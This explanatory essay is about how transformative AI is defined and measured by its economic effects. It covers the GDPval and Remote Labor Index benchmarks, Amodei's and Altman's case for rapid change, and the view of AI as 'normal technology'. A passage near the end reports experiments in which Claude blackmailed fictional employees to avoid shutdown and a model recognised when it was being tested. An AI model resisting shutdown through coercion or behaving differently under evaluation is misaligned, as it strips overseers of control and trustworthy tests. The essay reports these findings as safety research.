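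"Transformative AI" is defined entirely by its effects. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. It need not resemble a human mind. A few narrow systems that made energy nearly free and cured most diseases could qualify, while a fully general system too expensive to run would not. Transformative AI also would not have to do most kinds of work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited set of fields where the most capable models bring the highest returns, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They think it is a mistake to build a general benchmark around each sector's share of the economy.

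Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra made the definition more exact in a 2020 draft report on forecasting. She estimated that world economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. She therefore defined transformative AI as software that would speed up growth tenfold, from around 3% a year today to roughly 30%, if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Under this definition, a system can qualify even if a slow or hostile government limits its use. But people can't tell whether it qualifies from actual growth figures alone. They would need a model of how the economy would have grown if the software had been used that widely.

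### Nadella's growth test

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would rather judge AI by economic growth. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He compared AI to the steam engine and said that "the real benchmark is the world growing at 10%", according to *Microsoft CEO says there is an 'overbuild' of AI systems* in Tom's Hardware. He expected the main winners to be the industries that use AI rather than the companies that sell it. He gave other numbers in the same answer, including 5% after inflation for developed countries, so the 10% is best taken as an order of magnitude.

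The proposal is appealing because a model can't raise the world's output without being useful to a great many people, whereas a company can prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on similar puzzles. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* makes a forecast on much the same scale, that AI will enable "double-digit GDP growth". Microsoft had a financial interest in how AGI was defined, since its contract with OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, but that is no reason to think Nadella's test is a bad one.

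Nadella's benchmark is very demanding, though, at several times the 1% or 2% a year by which the British economy grew during the Industrial Revolution. Economists would also have to rule out other causes before attributing such growth to AI, since China's economy grew by close to 10% a year for three decades without it. GDP also leaves out some benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning the value they receive beyond what they pay. Very little of that would show up in Nadella's figure.

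### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks come closer to measuring the Charter's definition than the tests of mental ability do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and property managers. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and have the largest total wages in their sector among occupations that people do mostly on computers. Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of American wages.

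Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, any files needed and a finished product made by a person. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's product with the AI's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

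In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved that score by winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest setting, won 50% and tied 21%, so whether it outperformed professionals at "most" of these tasks depends on whether ties count.

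The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 past projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of review. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Some failures were basic, such as an 8-second video for a project that called for 8 minutes.

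| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system does | One task from an occupation | An entire freelance project |
| Usual product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score in 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

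The 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Both 2026 scores in the table predate the release of stronger models, so neither shows what the best AI can do now.

### Why tasks and projects give different pictures

Taken alone, GDPval would suggest that AI had overtaken most professionals at desk work, while the Remote Labor Index would suggest that it could barely do any. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the index does not fall as the human completion time rises, which counts against Brand and Burnham's earlier suggestion that the gap is partly due to the index's longer projects. Models take minutes to finish some jobs that would take a person hours, such as coding, but fail at quick ones such as transcribing a piece of music.

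The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, and Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from systems being unable to check such work after producing it. This limitation matters less for writing than for work such as architectural drawing.

Projects also require all the parts to be right and to fit together. If a project had ten parts and a system got each one right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Real figures are messier. The Center for AI Safety describes a project in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but delivered it with a crude, malformed 3D model of a different-looking room.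 The picture might have won a comparison if the task had been only to make a picture of a bathroom, but the client needed it to show the bathroom in the plan.

Some of the gap, and some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, comes from the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave systems one hour and little relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the spending limit as $30 a project. For the newest results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications, raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI to criticise the work before delivery. The newer setup is a fairer test of what the models can do, but the models themselves have not necessarily improved sixfold.

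Neither benchmark covers the parts of a job that involve working out what needs to be done. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham conclude that if AI systems scored very highly on such benchmarks, people would delegate more of their work to AI and spend more time checking it, but entire jobs would still not disappear.

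Epoch AI has tried to include some of the missing parts by testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The first round had only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform in nursing or law. They do suggest that a model can do about two-thirds of what someone asked for and still fall short of what an employer needs.

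### From doing the work to changing the economy

Most people want to know what AGI will do to their jobs and to the world, and definitions based on work and effects address that question. But those effects depend on much more than the system.

An AI system may be able to do some work and still not be worth using for it. GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who needed an average of 404 minutes. But someone has to check the result, which took 109 minutes, and GPT-5's work was better than the human's only 39% of the time. If a professional redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average comes to about 360 minutes, including checking and the few minutes GPT-5 needs, a saving of about a tenth. On the Remote Labor Index, if Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in attempts, compared with an average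 freelance price of $633. The $950 figure is an upper limit, since many attempts cost less than $150.

A system's economic effects also depend on law and custom. If a country requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription, a system that prescribes better than any doctor will not replace one there. The same system could have much larger effects in a country without that rule, and a definition based on actual effects would then make it transformative only in the second country. The Charter's definition avoids this problem if "outperform" refers to what a system could do, but showing what it could do then requires something like GDPval, with all the difficulties of choosing tasks and judges.

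Clients also change what they ask for. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found demand for freelance work shifting as AI use grew, with larger budgets for AI-related projects. Over time, fewer people will be paid to do the work in a benchmark made from freelance jobs completed before 2025.

Even with perfect measurements, there might be no particular day when a system began to outperform humans at most work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found substantial steady improvement across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, a system could begin to outperform humans at most work without anyone noticing until the next survey. The effect would take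 even longer to appear in growth statistics, because businesses would first have to buy the system, reorganise around it and produce more.

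## The case that AGI would change more than any earlier technology

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so a slow start wouldn't set AGI apart from earlier technologies. The leaders of several AI companies still expect it to change more than those technologies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that what people can do with AI "will dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that the change could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times as fast.

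Neither of them offered a calculation. The reasoning behind such claims is in longer essays, mostly by Altman and by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary software helps a worker with part of a job, whereas AGI could do the whole job.
2. Once a company has trained such a system, it can run many copies of it, each faster than a person, day and night.
3. The supply of skilled work would then grow with the number of computer chips instead of the number of people.
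4. Some of that work would be science, including research on AI itself, and the discoveries would speed up everything else.

None of the leaders makes the argument in quite this form, and they emphasize different parts of it. The argument is also conditional, so someone can accept that a machine with these abilities would transform the world and still doubt that anyone will build one soon.

### Doing part of a job and doing all of it

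In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the history of farming to explain how AGI would differ from earlier technology. If machines do 90% of a farmer's job, the farmer can spend the whole day on the remaining 10% and get ten times as much done. If they do 99%, the farmer gets a hundred times as much done. The farmer's share of the work shrinks, but the job still can't be finished without the farmer, so wages can keep rising. Once machines do 100% of the job, wages lose that support, because output depends on how many machines there are and hiring another farmer adds nothing.

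Farm workers could move to jobs that tractors couldn't do. Amodei would bet strongly against the same happening with AI, because he expects it to be good at the new jobs too. He calls it "a general labor substitute for humans". He also expects the gaps in its abilities to close quickly. Developers look for tasks that a model fails at, collect examples and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Developers dealt with this fairly soon, though many people had thought the weakness was permanent.

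Programming is the field where AI has taken on the most work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, though people still chose most of the goals. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system reported in 2026 completed only about one freelance project in six to a client's satisfaction. The claim that AI will do all of many jobs is therefore an extrapolation from its observed ability to do part of them.

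Going from 90% to 100% is a bigger extrapolation than it sounds, because nearly everything that would make AGI different from a tractor comes in the last few percent. Hands are also a favourable example, because anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, so a developer can easily collect thousands of corrected pictures. Examples of good judgement about which project a firm should start are much harder to collect, since nobody knows the right answer for years. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce this kind of judgement, but replies that most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well.

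Physical jobs need robots as well. Amodei points out that machines already do much of the work in manufacturing, and he expects powerful AI to speed up the design of robots and then control them. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that robotics was "still a little bit in the research phase". A system that could do every desk job would still leave plumbing and most nursing to people for a while. Amodei argues that even a disruption limited to mental work would be larger and faster than any before it.

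### Copies, speed and chips

Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, and those chips could later run the millions of copies described in the definition of powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that the copies would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He bases this on systems from 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

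A million copies working at ten times human speed would do roughly as much as ten million people working the same hours. But the copies could run for all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so they would match about 42 million full-time workers. That is close to the 50 million geniuses Amodei asks readers to imagine in his 2026 essay, although he doesn't explain where his number comes from. At a hundred times human speed, the copies would match about 420 million workers.

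The comparison with electricity most favours the developers' case on the supply of skilled workers. Electric motors multiplied what each worker could do, but the number of engineers still depended on how many children people had and how long they spent at school. The world's population now grows by less than 1% a year. Copies of a machine expert would avoid that delay, as Gubrud noted in 1997. To double its machine engineers, a company would need twice as many chips and the electricity to run them, which would be expensive but would take less than a generation.

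In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. If those robots could then mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories, they could build more robots, chip factories and data centres. As data centre construction became automated, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity.

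He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. A kilowatt-hour, which costs most households well under a dollar, would therefore cover about 2,900 queries. But doing a job takes far more computing than answering an average query. When Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on a research problem for a total of 800 hours, the computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. That is much less than a researcher earns, but it is closer to an ordinary wage than to the price of electricity.

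Much of this part of the argument describes things that already happen. Companies copy trained models, the models work faster than people, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. It is uncertain whether there will be enough hardware. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power for even its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it had already given up generating video. Anthropic likewise accepts that the pace of building chip factories and power grids may be what holds AI back. People will have to build these until the robots Altman describes exist.

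Ten million copies of one expert are also less useful than ten million different experts. If a lawyer misreads a clause, a colleague with another background may catch the error, but a second copy of the same model will often repeat it. Amodei raises this problem when he discusses safety. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models, so they could all fail in the same way. He suggests specialising groups of copies for different tasks, which would help somewhat. The 42 million in the calculation above is therefore better read as an amount of labour than as a number of different experts.

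### Science and the speed of discovery

Speeding up science can improve medicine, farming, energy and computers, whereas speeding up accounting mainly improves accounting. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Altman (2023) describes AGI mostly as a "force multiplier" that would help people with almost any mental task. He treats AI that speeds up science as a special case, perhaps with more impact than everything else.

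Amodei, who used to work in biology, gives the most detailed version of this case. He imagines a virtual biologist that would decide which experiments to run, invent new methods, and direct laboratory robots or human assistants. He complains that people instead picture AI in biology as a tool for analysing data that scientists have collected.

Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. These discoveries arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a shortage of talent limits their number. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could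 be used to edit genes in general. Successful projects have often had little money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

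The evidence fits Amodei's explanation, but it also fits others. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and the best students, all of which help with the next. CRISPR looks obvious now because we know how it turned out. In 1990 it was one of many unexplained oddities in bacteria, and nobody could have known which of them deserved 25 years of attention. Millions of virtual biologists could investigate all of them, which supports Amodei's case, but they would need laboratories for the experiments. He offers AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve a problem that people had worked on carefully for decades without success. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent those decades determining in laboratories, and many areas of biology have no comparable collection of data.

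Altman predicted in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights. Brockman has described a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. By December 2026, Altman was saying that OpenAI's next models would help people discover new science, and that startups were doing in a weekend what would once have felt like years of work, as Business Standard (2026) reported from an Amazon conference. These are anecdotes from people with a product to sell, but Altman's 2025 prediction seems to have been roughly right. The early successes are mostly in mathematics, theory and programming, where a machine can check many of its ideas without waiting for a lab experiment.

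AI research is unusual among the sciences because, when AI does it, the results improve the researcher. Altman writes that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. He calls the present use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. By June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026).

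Amodei has become more confident about this loop. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he expected it to happen but to matter less than people might imagine, because other things would soon limit what extra intelligence could achieve. In January 2026 he wrote that it had already started, and that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help. In the earlier essay, he describes 5 to 10 years of work by systems somewhat better than Nobel Prize winners, but barely discusses what happens if they become far more capable during that time. If his later view is right, his forecast for biology may be too cautious, at least until the other limits slow progress.

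### What extra intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei argues that people should ask, of any task, how much being smarter would help and how soon. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that intelligence can't simply replace, though it could get around some of them in time.

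| Limit | Amodei's example | What AI might do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Develop methods that replace some animal experiments with tests in a dish |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the measurements to choose between their theories | Help people build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow so fast in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead | Very little |
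| Constraints from humans | Rules for clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Help improve the trial system, or make some human trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The first of these limits alone can prevent a large speed-up. Suppose developing a drug takes four years of thinking and planning and six years of growing cells, testing animals and following patients. An AI that did all the thinking and planning instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, far short of a tenfold speed-up.

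Amodei's answer is to run many projects at once. A thousand projects would still take six years each, but they would all finish in the sixth year. This only works when the projects are independent. If one discovery depends on another, the delays add up, and a window of 5 to 10 years leaves time for just one six-year round. That is why he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, even though he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10.

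So his forecast depends heavily on shortening the waits, especially for clinical trials. He blames some of the delay on bureaucracy but most of it on weak drugs. A trial of a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients to give an equally reliable result, and the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life. Better drugs would need smaller, quicker trials. He thinks it's realistic for the process to take about a year from start to finish, and points out that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. But those vaccines had enormous public funding, and the infection was so common that the trials soon showed whether they worked. Trials of drugs for slow diseases would take longer to show this.

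He supports some of his more specific forecasts better than others. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, and he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. For his forecast to come true, AI would therefore have to do somewhat more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

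He also thinks lifespans could double to 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century. This argument is much weaker because, as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, particularly among children, and slowing ageing would require entirely different treatments. He also admits that people might not know within 5 to 10 years whether the treatments had worked, since they would have to wait to see how long everyone lived.

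The human constraints are the hardest to forecast. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked. He expects medicine to do better, because people generally use drugs once they exist. He is much less sure that AI can make poor countries rich, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way and people may not trust its advice. Even for medicine, he guesses that only about half of the benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

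### Where the leaders differ

Altman is less specific than Amodei about obstacles. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy people could in theory have anything else, and adds "good governance" in brackets. That phrase covers most of what Amodei calls constraints from humans, but abundant energy would not make a clinical trial finish sooner.

Altman is also more willing to use the word "singularity", meaning the point at which technology surpasses human abilities. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising the term in a 2005 book, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and that people would merge with computers around 2045. Altman thinks the process has begun but will feel manageable, because people get used to each advance and start asking for the next. He expects the 2030s to be unlike any earlier time, though people will still love their families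 and swim in lakes. Amodei avoids the word for his own view, and he expects a more painful transition.

Altman and Amodei disagree most clearly about jobs. Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He thinks the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide because its machines replaced a much narrower range of abilities.

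Altman's best reply is that people care about other people in a way they don't care about machines. Crowds still follow human chess champions, decades after Deep Blue. Amodei is less certain about this than about most other points, though he notes that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist. The chess example doesn't settle the question, since very few people earn a living from chess.

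The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that people can keep working even if AI is better at everything. If an AI is a thousand times better than people at law but only twice as good at gardening, and there isn't enough AI for both, it makes sense to use the AI for law and leave the gardening to people. Amodei used this argument in 2024 to explain why people would stay employed in the short run, but he was more doubtful in 2026. He argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even the small cost of dealing with a human worker could outweigh the gain, and wages might be very low. Much depends on how scarce chips are, because hiring a person is only worthwhile while the AI has a more valuable use elsewhere.

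OpenAI's leaders have also described the scale of the change in different ways. Six weeks after writing that AI would dwarf electricity, Altman co-wrote *Built for broad benefit* with Pachocki. It describes electricity reaching an American town in the 1920s and says the same thing is happening again. It also says that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. This is what OpenAI wants, which is consistent with the claim that AGI could do the whole job, and employers who can buy a machine that does so may want something else.

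Hassabis shares Amodei's interest in science, and AlphaFold is the best-known result he can point to. He has been more cautious about how close AGI is, saying it may need further breakthroughs. Brockman, by contrast, told Kantrowitz that text models are "going to go to AGI". Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is hard to test because he hasn't said what would be ten times bigger. His claim about speed is easier to interpret, since it means roughly a century of change in a decade.

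Other technology leaders stress the part of the argument closest to their own business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, said in 2024 that the next industrial revolution had begun, and he calls data centres factories that produce intelligence. Elon Musk, who is developing humanoid robots at Tesla, extends the argument to physical labour and predicts that work will become optional. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in 2025 that he wanted to give people a personal superintelligence for their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that he said would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

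### The same premise as a warning

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They expected superintelligence to be more powerful than any earlier technology, for both good and harm. They wanted an international authority to inspect the largest projects, similar to the monitoring of nuclear energy.

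The abilities that would make AGI useful would also make it dangerous. A very large corporation employs hundreds of thousands of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. A system that did the same amount of work would need hardly any of them. Amodei applies this to governments. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who refuse some orders because they are too cruel, but an army of autonomous drones would carry out those orders too. He also argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing people's work, and that ordinary people would lose that leverage if AI did most of it.

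In his 2026 essay, Amodei compares the data centre full of geniuses to a new country that a national security adviser has to assess. The country appears suddenly, with 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The adviser would want to know whether it was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, and whether a dictator or a company controlled it. Even a peaceful country might put most of the world's workers out of a job. When the essay was published, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world.

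Amodei doesn't think AI will inevitably try to take control. The usual argument is that a system trained to pursue many goals will learn to seek power because power helps with all of them, but he considers this too abstract to prove anything about real systems. He worries instead that developers can't reliably predict what training will produce. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei replies that real training may include similar situations that developers only recognise as a problem afterwards. The usual tests may miss the resulting behaviour, since one Claude model could recognise when it was being tested.

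Amodei also worries about people misusing an obedient system. Making a biological weapon takes years of training and discipline, and people who have both usually have careers and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random seldom has the skill, but an AI that could guide anyone through the work would supply it. Amodei admits that such people may lack the patience for a process that takes months, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on that.

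Altman agrees that power could end up with a few companies, and his remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI. In a February 2025 essay, he suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth and conceded that technology doesn't bring equality by itself (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI*, 2025). Such a budget would spread the use of AI more widely than control of it, because the company that owned the data centre could still change the system or switch it off. Altman also says all of this depends on first solving the alignment problem, which means ensuring that AI does what people really want over the long term. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that the stakes are this high, but he objects to Altman's reassuring tone and thinks things will go badly by default.

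If Amodei's limits on what intelligence can do for biology hold, they apply to his warnings too. A billion armed drones need factories, metal and batteries, which intelligence alone can't supply. Amodei answers that AI could take over existing robots and vehicles, and that surveillance and propaganda need little besides computers. The dangers from software are therefore more immediate than the drone army.

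The limits also slow good uses more than bad ones. When Amodei lists human constraints, he assumes a system that respects the law and avoids harming people. A new cancer drug needs trials, approval and patients who agree to take it, but an attack on a hospital's computers doesn't, so some harms could arrive well before most cures.

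## The case that AI is an ordinary technology, though an important one

Amodei expects clinical trials, laws and people's habits to slow AI down, but he still thinks it could fit a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such obstacles will spread AI's effects over several decades. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have since developed it in a newsletter that now has the same name.

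The word "normal" has confused many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, that he expects AI to transform mental work as earlier machines transformed physical work. Mounk replied that anything on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. He has a point about the word, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree with people like Amodei about how fast the change will come and whether people will stay in control of it.

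Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if AI keeps improving rapidly, and they don't predict that it will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged. That September, in a guide to their views in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they warned that these new sympathisers might have misunderstood it. Because their view is about AI's effects, we have to test it by looking at what people do with AI, not at benchmark scores.

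### Four stages, each with its own speed

The argument starts from a standard theory of how innovations spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation for the World Bank, gives an example for each of four stages. The obstacles in the table come from the essay and the guide.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent methods | Large language models | The cost of computing; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
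| Companies build products | A code editor with AI built in | Unreliable results; know-how that nobody has written down |
| People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Learning new tools and changing habits |
| Organisations and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation | Restructuring firms, changing rules, getting many parties to agree |

The gap between a method and a product can be very large. AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more places and collect more data, which was then used to improve the software. That took more than two decades because a mistake could kill someone, so companies could only expand a little at a time.

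Some mistakes stay hidden until a product reaches its users. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly detecting the doctors' own diagnoses.

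Errors matter less in most offices, but the know-how there is harder to obtain. An accounts clerk may know that one supplier always bills twice in December, which no model can learn from the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to learn such things sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, raises the possibility in its subtitle that AGI might be impossible to develop in an ivory tower.

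People may hardly use a good product even after it becomes available. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. For a 40-hour week, that averages 12 to 84 minutes per worker.

The last stage is the least predictable because nobody can complete it alone. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology. Everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay, but an airline can't simply buy a modern system.

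### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners had reason to hold off, because those who switched to electricity found that it didn't make their factories much more efficient.

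The reason was the layout. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest as it was. The big gains came once they gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order the work required. That meant redesigning the building, learning by trial and error how to run a production line, giving workers more autonomy, and hiring and training them differently.

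If an insurer gives its claims staff a chatbot for writing letters, but each letter still waits three weeks for a manager's approval, customers will barely notice. To pay claims faster, the insurer would have to change who approves what, and a regulator might have to agree.

But AI doesn't require a new building, because it reaches office workers through the computers and programs they already have. A software company can add an assistant to its word processor overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to something without using it. They point out that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

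That example also supports the other side. GPT-5 chose automatically between quick answers and long reasoning, and the use of long reasoning rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because the developers changed the software to suit them.

AI might also help with its own adoption, which electric motors could not do. A capable system could study how the insurer handles claims, propose a better arrangement, write the software to connect the parts, and train the staff. There is little sign of this yet. OpenAI still sends engineers to help customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery company, use its models. A manager who would lose a department might also resist the change, however good the plan was. The history of electrification is good evidence that reorganising matters more than installing the equipment, but much weaker evidence that AI will need 40 years.

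### How quickly people and firms are taking up AI

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, written two years later, concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months close to meaningless. A popular chart compares ChatGPT with Facebook and Instagram, which are of little use until your friends join, with Spotify, which at first required an invitation, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. Threads, a social app from the owner of Instagram, at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but turned out to be "something of a dud". Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. This is a good objection to the chart, but it doesn't show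 that adoption is slow.

Adoption figures from 2026 partly support each side. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in the United States used generative AI in May 2026, and that the share was still rising steadily. The share of firms using AI is much lower. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in the US Census Bureau's survey, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

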